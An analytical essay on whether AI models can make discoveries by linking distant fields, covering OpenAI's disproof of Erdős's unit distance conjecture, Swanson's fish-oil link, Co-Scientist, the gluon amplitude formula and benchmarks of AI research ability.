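Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. Applying the rule "double the number" to 3 gives 6, and the answer is certain. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results, as when someone sees 1 become 2 and 3 become 6 and concludes that the rule is doubling. Abduction invents a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction.

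General relativity is Zahavy's main example because there was so little data to learn from. Newton's theory already fitted nearly every observation. The best-known exception was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet. According to a theory associated with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, discovery is only a matter of finding the shortest description of the data, but then there would have been hardly any reason to look beyond Newton. Einstein could not have deduced his axioms either, since deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that a language model could plausibly prove the consequences of Einstein's axioms but is structurally incapable of coming up with the axioms themselves. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a model of the physical world that includes images and other sensory data, in which an AI system could run thought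 experiments like the one with the lift.

An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, also described by 张, gives Zahavy some support. They gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system instead of the one they shared. However, this model was specialised for orbits, and one also trained on physics texts might have done better.

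Zahavy makes a good case that Einstein did more than fit data, but this is much weaker evidence that language models are "structurally incapable" of doing the same. A language model can propose a hypothesis in words, deduce what would follow, and discard it if the consequences are wrong. Recent models did something similar when they worked out the hidden rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those rules are far simpler than the axioms of relativity, and there are far fewer possibilities to consider. This suggests that the models differ from Einstein in degree, in how well they can search a very large space of ideas, and Zahavy would need to show why no amount of improvement could close the gap.

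The newsletter The Ruffian discusses Zahavy's point that great scientists were often guided by convictions that had little to do with evidence. Kepler had a mystical belief in the importance of the sun, and Faraday expected the forces of nature to be connected because one God had made them all. The Ruffian compares these convictions to search heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. If that's right, they may be less of an obstacle for language models than Zahavy supposes, because scientists wrote their convictions down. A developer could have a thousand copies of a model each pursue a different one, although most would lead to no discovery, as with most such convictions in people.

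Mullainathan takes a position between the two. When an AI system disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced small new abstractions. But the disproof built on ideas already in the mathematical literature, and Mullainathan doesn't rank it with Einstein's work. Physics has no comparably clear case yet, and a preprint on quantum gravity written with the help of GPT-6 Astra has had a mixed reception, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

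Smaller discoveries would test transfer better than relativity would. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions that appeared soon after 1930, including Igor Sikorsky's helicopter, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's method of photocopying. Carlson's patent is especially suitable because it combined static electricity with materials that conduct when light falls on them to solve an office problem. Testing a model on a few hundred cases like this would give a success rate.

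### The shortage of old text

Such a test needs a much stronger vintage model than any described so far. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest vintage models. In October, Wilkowski (2026) wrote in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* that there was still too little ready-to-use historical text to build really large ones.

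Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That is probably less than a tenth of what Llama 3 trained on in 2024, and a 1911 cutoff would leave even less. The models that now prove old conjectures are far more capable than the original ChatGPT.

Reinforcement learning might make up some of the difference. A program can check a mathematical answer without teaching a model any modern physics, and old examination papers contain plenty of problems to train on. But if RLVR mostly brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, a vintage model would have fewer to bring out. A fair Einstein test may therefore not be possible until models can learn much more from each page of training text.

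## A geometry problem solved with number theory

A fair Einstein test may be some way off, but people have asked a similar question about ordinary modern models. In *Dwarkesh’s Question*, a 2025 Marginal Revolution post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorized nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Patel had received no good answers. The blog's author had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them, but was less sure by 2025.

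OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points in the plane. The disproof uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers.

The problem was well known and open, so contamination is less of a worry than in most tests, but it still needs ruling out. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, an OpenAI vice president announced in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found solutions already in the literature. This time nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and looked for its sources. They found earlier uses of its tools, but no earlier disproof.

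### How many pairs can be one unit apart

Erdős asked for the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a line give 8 pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. In general, a line of n points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n when n is large.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some diagonal steps also have length one. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a grid with a spacing of 1/5 gives each point 12 partners instead of 4, except near the edges. By choosing the spacing carefully, he could get at least

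n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n also grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must fall to 1 for every arrangement, and offered $300, later $500, for a proof or disproof.

The known upper limit was much higher. Two circles of radius one cross at most twice, so any two points share at most two partners. Erdős used this to derive a limit of order n^(3/2). Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered it to n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved on that exponent since.

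OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed δ above zero, and for infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. It did not work out a value for δ. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) showed that δ can be 0.014.

Dividing n^(1.014) by n gives n^0.014 pairs per point. Each doubling of n multiplies this number by 2^0.014, an increase of about 1 percent, however large n already is. With Erdős's grid, the percentage gain from each doubling shrinks towards zero as n grows.

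One percent is so little that n must double about 71 times to double the number of pairs per point. The grid's constant C is about 0.69, and with that value the new formula overtakes the grid's only when n has hundreds of quintillions of digits, so nobody could have discovered the advantage by drawing examples. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* shows a small arrangement built in a similar way to the new one. It has 1,345 points and 5,916 pairs, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632 pairs.

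### From the grid to larger number systems

Erdős's grid already depends on number theory. The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Plotted with a across and b up, they form a square grid, and a + bi lies at a distance of √(a² + b²) from zero. Multiplying two of them multiplies their distances from zero. Some ordinary primes also have factors among the Gaussian integers:

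5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)

13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from zero, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four ways to choose the factors, and rotating each result by quarter turns gives 16 points. If the grid spacing is 1/√65, all 16 are exactly one unit from zero.

Every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has factors like these, so each additional prime doubles the number of partners.

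| Primes used | Radius of the circle, in grid steps | Partners per point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 5, 13 | 8.1 | 16 |
| 5, 13, 17 | 33.2 | 32 |
| 5, 13, 17, 29 | 179 | 64 |

The circle has to fit inside the grid, and each new prime multiplies the circle's radius by the prime's square root. Since the primes get larger, doubling the number of partners takes a bigger increase in the number of points each time, which is why the gain fades.

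The model replaced the Gaussian integers with number systems in which a single prime has many more factors. These systems belong to number fields, which mathematicians build by adding solutions of equations, such as √5, to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, which is two for numbers of the form a + bi. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that needs only the prime 101. In its fields of degree 2f, 101 splits into f pairs of factors instead of one pair, so the number of ways to choose factors grows exponentially with f without any larger primes.

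When the degree is above two, such numbers crowd together everywhere in the plane instead of forming a grid. The proof treats them as a regular grid in a space of 2f dimensions, keeps only the points inside a region of fixed radius, and projects them onto the plane. A symmetry of the fields keeps the relevant steps short in every dimension, so a point well inside the region stays inside after a step of length one.

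Both the number of points and the number of partners per point now grow exponentially with f. Suppose, for illustration, that raising f by one multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of partners per point by 1.1. Then each point has n^δ partners, with δ = log 1.1 / log 1,000, or about 0.014. This exponent stays the same as n grows, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

The hard part is that a choice of factors may not correspond to an actual number. In most number fields, unique factorization works only for ideals, which are sets of numbers that can stand in for missing factors. The class number, h, is the number of kinds of ideal in a field. If there are N choices of factors, at least N/h of them are of the same kind, and comparing those choices produces actual numbers with the right length. The proof therefore works only if h grows more slowly than N.

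A field's class number is at most about as large as its discriminant, a whole number that measures how complicated the field is. The proof needs an infinite sequence of fields whose degree keeps rising while the discriminant grows only exponentially with the degree. Class field towers provide such a sequence, because each field in a tower extends the one below it without adding new prime factors to the discriminant.

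Some towers stop after a few steps, but the Golod–Shafarevich theorem gives a condition under which a tower never stops. The symmetries of the whole tower form a group with d generators (basic symmetries) and r relations (equations the generators must satisfy). If r is at most d²/4, the group is infinite, and so is the tower. Alon and colleagues allow the odd primes from 3 to 17 in the discriminant, which gives 5 generators and at most 5 relations. Forcing 101 to split adds one relation, for a total of at most 6, which satisfies the condition because 5²/4 = 6.25.

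This short version of the proof gives a δ of only about 6×10^−38. Sawin reached 0.014 by sharpening every step. The model's original argument was more complicated than necessary, with a different kind of tower and many primes where one is enough. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the proof, 14,831 lines long, that assumes two earlier theorems, both from the theory of these towers.

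### How the model reached number theory

OpenAI's researchers gave the conjecture to the model and asked whether Erdős was right, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. Outside experts have seen only an edited version, which OpenAI published as *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. It may be tidier than the real search.

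The model began with Erdős's grid, including the role of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It then looked for a better construction. In one attempt, it took several steps of length one in different directions and used every possible sum of them as a point. Ten steps give 1,024 points and 5,120 pairs one unit apart, but for large n this construction gives far fewer such pairs than the grid. Another attempt used powers of (3 + 4i)/5, which led back to the Gaussian integers. The model also considered ways to prove the conjecture, including methods that Larry Guth and Nets Katz had used on a related problem about distances, and found them too weak.

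The coordinates in a best possible arrangement can always be chosen to be solutions of polynomial equations, but the degree may be enormous. The model first treated this as an obstacle to a proof. It then turned to larger fields, suggesting that the high degree might produce counterexamples, and wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Soon afterwards it noted that the extra dimensions might cancel the gain, and tried other approaches.

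According to Arul Shankar, a number theorist who contributed to the paper by Alon and colleagues, the model went quickly through a vast range of ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. He says it spent most of its effort trying to find a counterexample, although nearly all experts believed the conjecture was true.

Erdős had already linked the geometry problem to number theory in 1946. The model added a link to class field towers, and Sawin explains why people had missed it. The natural way to generalize the grid is to pick one larger field and take points from ever larger regions. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks, so people had no reason to expect richer fields to help. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and let the degree of the field grow.

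At least one person had come close. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine mathematicians, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but that seemed hard to think through and unlikely to work.

After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of computing power. Understanding AI reports that even with the most computing power, the internal model succeeded only about half the time. That rate is high for a problem that had been open for 80 years, but OpenAI picked this problem for the test because a model had already solved it, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on other problems of similar difficulty.

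A weaker model, GPT-5.5, could also disprove the conjecture after a small hint from Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan. Similarly, Gick and Holyoak's students could usually apply the story about the general once somebody told them to use it.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. In simplified form, the difficulty is

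2^k + t

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then takes. The term 2^k is there because an expert with no hints could try every possible one. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. Sawin suggested a later one, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short.

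If so, the model's ability to keep trying possibilities explains a good deal. Ten bits of hints mean about a thousand possibilities, which a model can work through, but 40 bits mean about a trillion. A model that finds connections by trying many of them could do very well on ten-bit problems and still fail on 40-bit ones.

### What was new

The main tools already existed. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about sorting ideals into classes, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers in which chosen primes split. Mathematicians had also used class field towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. But those problems naturally involve many dimensions, and nobody seems to have thought the towers useful for points in a plane. The model applied a known method to a new topic, which is the kind of transfer that worked best in the training experiments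 of Goudarzi and colleagues.

Melanie Matchett Wood, who also contributed to the paper, believes that the nine experts would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. According to Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, trust that other number fields would help, and know enough class field theory. Few people met all four conditions. A model trained on the literature of every field already has the knowledge, and having it try an unpopular idea takes little effort.

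The mathematicians disagree mainly about how much the result means. Noga Alon, who had heard Erdős mention the problem many times, calls the solution an outstanding achievement and notes that many excellent researchers had tried and failed. Shankar goes further and concludes that current models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them through. Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample that extends Erdős's own construction. A proof would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, which the disproof does not provide.

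Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. But he had at first thought the conjecture had been proved, and was relieved to learn it had been disproved, since one can imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

Shankar's description seems right for this proof. Letting the degree grow when the obvious calculation gave no reason to do so was an original step, even though every tool it required was already known. The proof is a weaker example of the insight Patel asked about, because Patel's imagined reader would notice the connection without anyone posing the problem. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no training aimed specifically at mathematics and no special software for searching through proofs. But the company ran it on a collection of Erdős problems,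 so people had already chosen the questions.

OpenAI has also kept the prompts, training data and amount of computing secret, which Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University has criticized, according to Smithsonian magazine. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether anything in them encouraged the model to look for a counterexample. Nothing published suggests that anyone told the model to use number fields.

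Bloom, Sawin and colleagues soon used similar techniques to resolve another Erdős problem, the sum-product conjecture, which held roughly that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. The model's result served as a hint for these human experts. Bloom had already thought about the problem a good deal, and said that people try harder once they know that something might be possible.

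The method doesn't extend easily to every related problem. Sawin looked at the distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have. A prime factor of size 101 at least doubles the number of choices in the unit distance problem, but it would improve the count in the distinct distances problem by only about 1 percent, which is too little to offset the growing discriminant.

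### Whether the case is typical

Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, said the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed something, but guessed, correctly, that such cases would not be rare. In early December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

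The count also weakens Gowers's reason for relief, since AI systems are evidently not limited to finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. But the count doesn't record where the ideas came from, so it can't show how many of the solutions depended on a link between distant fields.

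OpenAI's release of 6 October comes closer to giving a success rate. The company gave its agents about 4,000 problems and published solutions to 372, or roughly 9 percent. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, each solution took computing equivalent to about three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. OpenAI has published the agents' reasoning for only ten of the solved problems and no data on the failures, so nobody outside the company can count how often the agents looked for a distant connection and found none. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the prompt told the model it was meant to resolve the problem even if it was open, an assurance that a researcher choosing what to work on does not have.

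The ideas behind the best-known proofs of the autumn came about in different ways. After the unit distance result, a mathematician commented in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that AI had so far relied on existing techniques, often in creative ways, and that the big question was whether it could develop new ones. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, part of the October release, suggests that it can. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate solutions is as hard as finding exact solutions to some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) cites Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is stronger evidence of invention than the unit distance result, but weaker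 evidence of transfer between fields.

The same release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis excludes such points from a fixed strip. Human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, says it combines many things that people had toyed with but never put together. That makes it more like the unit distance proof than the Unique Games one, though the ideas it combines may come from more closely related fields.

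Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude model proved the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Their proof draws on several areas of mathematics. In a letter that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge traces it to Stepanov's argument about function fields, a parallel setting where mathematicians had already proved the analogous statement. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a solution repeats, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Ideas from Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves, led Alpöge and Claude to a substitute. They used a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

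This proof is less useful as evidence of unprompted connections, because Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler, already familiar version of the problem. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote in a note quoted by Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, so Claude did much of the work of adapting the borrowed methods. Keating's first impression was that the proof looked completely different from the quasi-Riemann one, so it may also contain new tools.

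In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure the breadth of such proofs. With Claude's help, Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics and counted how often a step in one field relied on a step in another. The Riemann proof had steps in the most fields, 12, and the largest share of links between fields, 29 percent. The other four were an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and three human proofs, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem.

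The comparison is suggestive but rough. Zador, who is not a mathematician, assigned steps to fields automatically, partly by file name, and two AI proofs are too few for a general claim. The Riemann proof began as 17 million lines of code, which people have since cut to 300,000 or fewer, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Some of the links Zador counted may have been in code the proof didn't need, so repeating the count on the shortened version would be a better test.

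## Connections between fields in biology, medicine and physics

Patel asked why a model that has memorized two literatures doesn't find a possible cure by combining them. Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, did this in 1986. He read two separate sets of articles and concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. Swanson called such links undiscovered public knowledge. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains the term as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in two fields are unaware of one another, so their literatures have no article in common.

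### Fish oil and cold fingers

Swanson's method links a substance, A, to a disease, C, through something that both literatures mention, B. According to *EpiphaNet*, which describes the search, articles on Raynaud's included a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Swanson then looked through research on those properties of blood, leaving out any title that mentioned Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. The chain is

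fish oil (A) → thinner blood, more flexible red cells (B) → relief from Raynaud's (C)

Three years later, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reported a clinical trial in which 32 patients took capsules of fish oil or olive oil. In the fish oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes within six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another illness, benefited. Among them, cold stopped triggering attacks in five of 11 who took fish oil and one of nine who took olive oil. With groups this small, a split at least that favourable would occur by chance about one time in eight even if fish oil did nothing. The investigators said they ran the trial because of fish oil's effect on blood vessels, and they measured blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers. Their results therefore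 support the link between fish oil and Raynaud's more than Swanson's explanation of it.

Finding a chain is much easier than knowing which one to believe. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible links to Raynaud's by how many intermediate terms they shared with it, and fish oil came only 1,025th. Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, counted more than 300 million possible disease-substance pairs in the index that medical librarians use.

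Some apparently new links have already been published. In 1988 Swanson described eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine. A German doctor had reported in 1973 that magnesium injections stopped migraine attacks in ten patients, but only two articles cited that report in the next fifteen years. In the decade after 1988, the German report and two other neglected papers on the subject received about 57 citations, and all but two of the citing articles also cited Swanson. Reviving a forgotten finding can be as useful to patients as making a new one, but it is weaker evidence of transfer.

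### Co-Scientist and Robin

Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), automates much of what Swanson did by hand. A scientist sets a goal, then some copies of Google's Gemini model search the literature and propose hypotheses while others criticise them. The system ranks the hypotheses in a tournament of debates and refines the best ones. The table gives its main biomedical results.

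| Proposal | Laboratory result | What was already known |
|---|---|---|
| Five existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, which oncologists picked from the system's top 30 | Three suppressed leukaemia cells and two had little effect | Binimetinib, the most potent, had already been in a trial for this leukaemia |
| Three drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia | One, KIRA6, suppressed some leukaemia cells | Researchers had studied KIRA6's target in this leukaemia, but not KIRA6 |
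| Three targets for treating liver scarring | Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue | Gottweis and colleagues call the targets novel; one of the drugs, vorinostat, was an approved cancer treatment |
| How certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria | The answer matched a research team's own experiments | The team had not yet published |

KIRA6 is the clearest new proposal among the leukaemia drugs, and its results were mixed. It halved survival at 10 nanomolar in the most sensitive leukaemia cells and at 180 in the non-leukaemia control cells, an 18-fold difference that Gottweis and colleagues emphasise. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose that worked on them would do more harm to the control cells. The system also proposed drug combinations. In one type of leukaemia cell, the drugs in most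 combinations reinforced each other, but in another type some of them interfered with each other.

The leukaemia proposals mostly stay within cancer research. The vorinostat proposal is closer to Swanson's fish oil link, because it applies a cancer drug to a liver disease. However, the developers themselves judged that link to be new, and an earlier report could have been overlooked, as the magnesium papers were, because the drug has a long record in another field.

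The bacterial result has attracted the most attention. The team wanted to know how the DNA, which carries genes for antibiotic resistance, reaches so many species. In two days, Co-Scientist proposed that it uses tails from different viruses that infect bacteria, which was what the team had found. The system can't have copied the answer, since it was unpublished. But Co-Scientist can search the web, and the team's earlier papers may have contained most of what it needed. The researchers also gave it a question that they already knew had an interesting answer. Both the question and the answer belong to microbiology.

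Expert ratings were less impressive than these examples. Biologists ranked Co-Scientist's proposals on 11 research goals against those of three ordinary language models. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and random ranking would average 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues warn that this evaluation is too small for firm conclusions. They also say the system would benefit from newer models such as Gemini 3, so these results probably understate what it could do now.

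Robin, released by the research organisation FutureHouse in 2025, covers more of the process. *CrossTrace* (Bouras, 2026) reports that Robin generates hypotheses, designs experiments and analyses the data, and that it identified a new treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The drug, ripasudil, already treats glaucoma, and FutureHouse reported that nobody had proposed it for dry macular degeneration before. The supporting experiments used retinal cells in a laboratory, so ripasudil is a candidate for clinical trials rather than an established treatment. Both diseases affect the eye, so this is a shorter step than the one from cancer to the liver.

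### A formula for gluons

In February 2026, a language model found a new formula about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists can check a formula much faster than doctors can test a drug. They calculate the probability of a collision's outcome from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. Every gluon has a positive or negative helicity, which describes its spin. According to a standard argument, if exactly one gluon has negative helicity, the amplitude is zero at tree level, the simplest level of calculation.

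Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, show that this argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. The alignment they study doesn't occur in ordinary spacetime. It requires a mathematical version with two dimensions of time, or momenta that are complex numbers. For four gluons, the main part of the amplitude is

A = ½(s_23 · s_41 + s_12 · s_34)

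where each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons it refers to. If all four are +1, A is 1. If one of them changes sign, A is 0. With five gluons the expression has eight terms, and with six it has 32.

The physicists worked these cases out by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified the expressions for the case where one gluon decays into all the others, and found that each reduced to a product. For six gluons, 32 terms became four factors. From this pattern the model guessed a formula for any number of gluons. A second, internal OpenAI model spent about 12 hours on the problem, reached the same formula and proved it, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). The physicists then checked the result by hand.

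Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) credits the main physical insight to people, because earlier physicists had pointed towards these amplitudes and the human authors chose the special alignment. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but its account agrees with the physics paper, which cites the earlier work. The model recognised a pattern in complicated algebra, which is a skill within one field. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist who first encountered these amplitudes about fifteen years ago, told OpenAI he had long thought that computers might automate the task of finding simple formulas.

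The same approach has since transferred to a very similar calculation for gravitons, the hypothetical particles that would carry gravity. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) gives a five-particle amplitude with 44 terms that reduces, in one region, to a product of three factors.

A less famous case comes closer to a link between fields. Alex Lupsasca, who co-wrote the gluon paper, had been stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars, fast-spinning dead stars. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* reports that an earlier version of ChatGPT solved it in 11 minutes, using an identity from an obscure Norwegian mathematics journal of the 1950s. Lupsasca had asked only for a solution, so the model seems to have made the connection without a hint. This is a single anecdote with no count of failures, and the model's answer contained a typo. Still,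 it illustrates what a very large memory might add to physics, since few astrophysicists would have known where to look.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

By October 2026 the best models could do most calculations a physicist might give them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for problems with unpublished answers and collected 50, in 11 areas from fluid flow to gravity. A typical problem would take a leading expert in the right speciality about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for less than $3 each on average. Several times it appeared to be wrong, but the experts then found the mistakes in their own solutions. It still solved 46 without web access, so it has evidently memorised a good deal of the physics literature.

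One problem is to find when information starts to escape from a certain kind of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. A solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and compute the answer numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, but GPT-6 Astra adapted them, which is a useful kind of near transfer.

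Chandra and colleagues describe the 50 problems as "turn-the-crank", meaning that each extends a known result with a known technique. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. But a model can be expert in 11 areas without using knowledge from one to solve a problem in another, and the test didn't require it to.

Chandra and colleagues also discuss why AI agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A physicist first has to build a theory, choose a good question and turn it into a calculation, but these problems started with all three steps already done. In the researchers' experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. When asked for new problems, they tend to dwell on details that people find dull. The researchers acknowledge that these are impressions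 rather than measurements.

Results on open problems are very different. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 14.0 percent on 82 unsolved questions from mathematics and theoretical physics, according to *OpenProblemBench* (2026). Four AI models judged the answers without reference solutions, so the figure is approximate. This is still a strong result for problems that specialists had left open, but it doesn't show how many of the solutions drew on a second field. Both tests also supplied the question. The Einstein test would be much harder, because the model would have to come up with the theory.

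### Training on reasoning from several sciences

If scientists in different fields reason in similar ways, training on examples from one field should help a model form hypotheses in another. Bouras tested this with CrossTrace, a set of 1,389 records that an AI model extracted from biomedical and AI research papers. Each record gives the state of knowledge before the paper, three to six steps of reasoning, and the resulting hypothesis. Scientists write up their reasoning after the fact, so these steps may not reflect how they came to the idea.

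The records also give a rough idea of how often researchers join separate literatures. By Bouras's classification, 59 percent of the papers mainly filled a known gap and 18 percent applied a method from one field to another. Only 12 papers, less than 1 percent, linked two literatures through a shared term as Swanson had. The training data for a model that imitates ordinary papers would therefore contain very few examples of such links.

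In the main experiment, Bouras trained three copies of a small model on 1,180 records each. One copy used CrossTrace, one used HypoGen (an existing collection of computer science papers), and one used half of each. The table shows how closely the models' hypotheses and short statements of the core insight matched those in the real papers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training data | CrossTrace test: hypothesis | CrossTrace test: core insight | HypoGen test: hypothesis | HypoGen test: core insight |
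|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossTrace only | 0.673 | 0.544 | 0.713 | 0.558 |
| HypoGen only | 0.567 | 0.488 | 0.769 | 0.609 |
| Half of each | 0.668 | 0.508 | 0.767 | 0.549 |

In each test, the mixed model's hypotheses were almost as close to the real ones as the specialist's. Bouras concludes that scientific reasoning transfers between fields. But the mixed model did clearly worse than both specialists on the core insight, and it had the lowest score of the three on the computer science papers. That counts against the conclusion, because the core insight is the part that most resembles a discovery.

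The two halves of the mixture also overlapped in subject. About 44 percent of CrossTrace's training records are about AI, so if Bouras sampled them evenly, roughly 72 percent of the mixed data was computer science. The experiment also lacks a fourth model trained on only 590 records, all from one collection. If 590 records were enough to learn the task, that model would have done as well as the mixed one, and the other half of the mixed data would have contributed nothing. CrossTrace is therefore weak evidence of transfer between sciences. Adding this comparison would take little time, since each training run took about 45 minutes.

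### Where discovery has sped up

Individual cases can't show whether AI has changed the overall pace of discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in long-running records. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had AI agents collect and analyse the data, and warns that some mistakes probably remain.

Software vulnerabilities showed the sharpest acceleration. Reported flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from six in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. The number that attackers were known to have exploited grew much more slowly. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had appeared in public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025.

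METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, though the effect was hard to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value. AI had also helped to solve three problems from well-known lists. This part of the note is now out of date, because it lists only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems as solved, and AI has since settled the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

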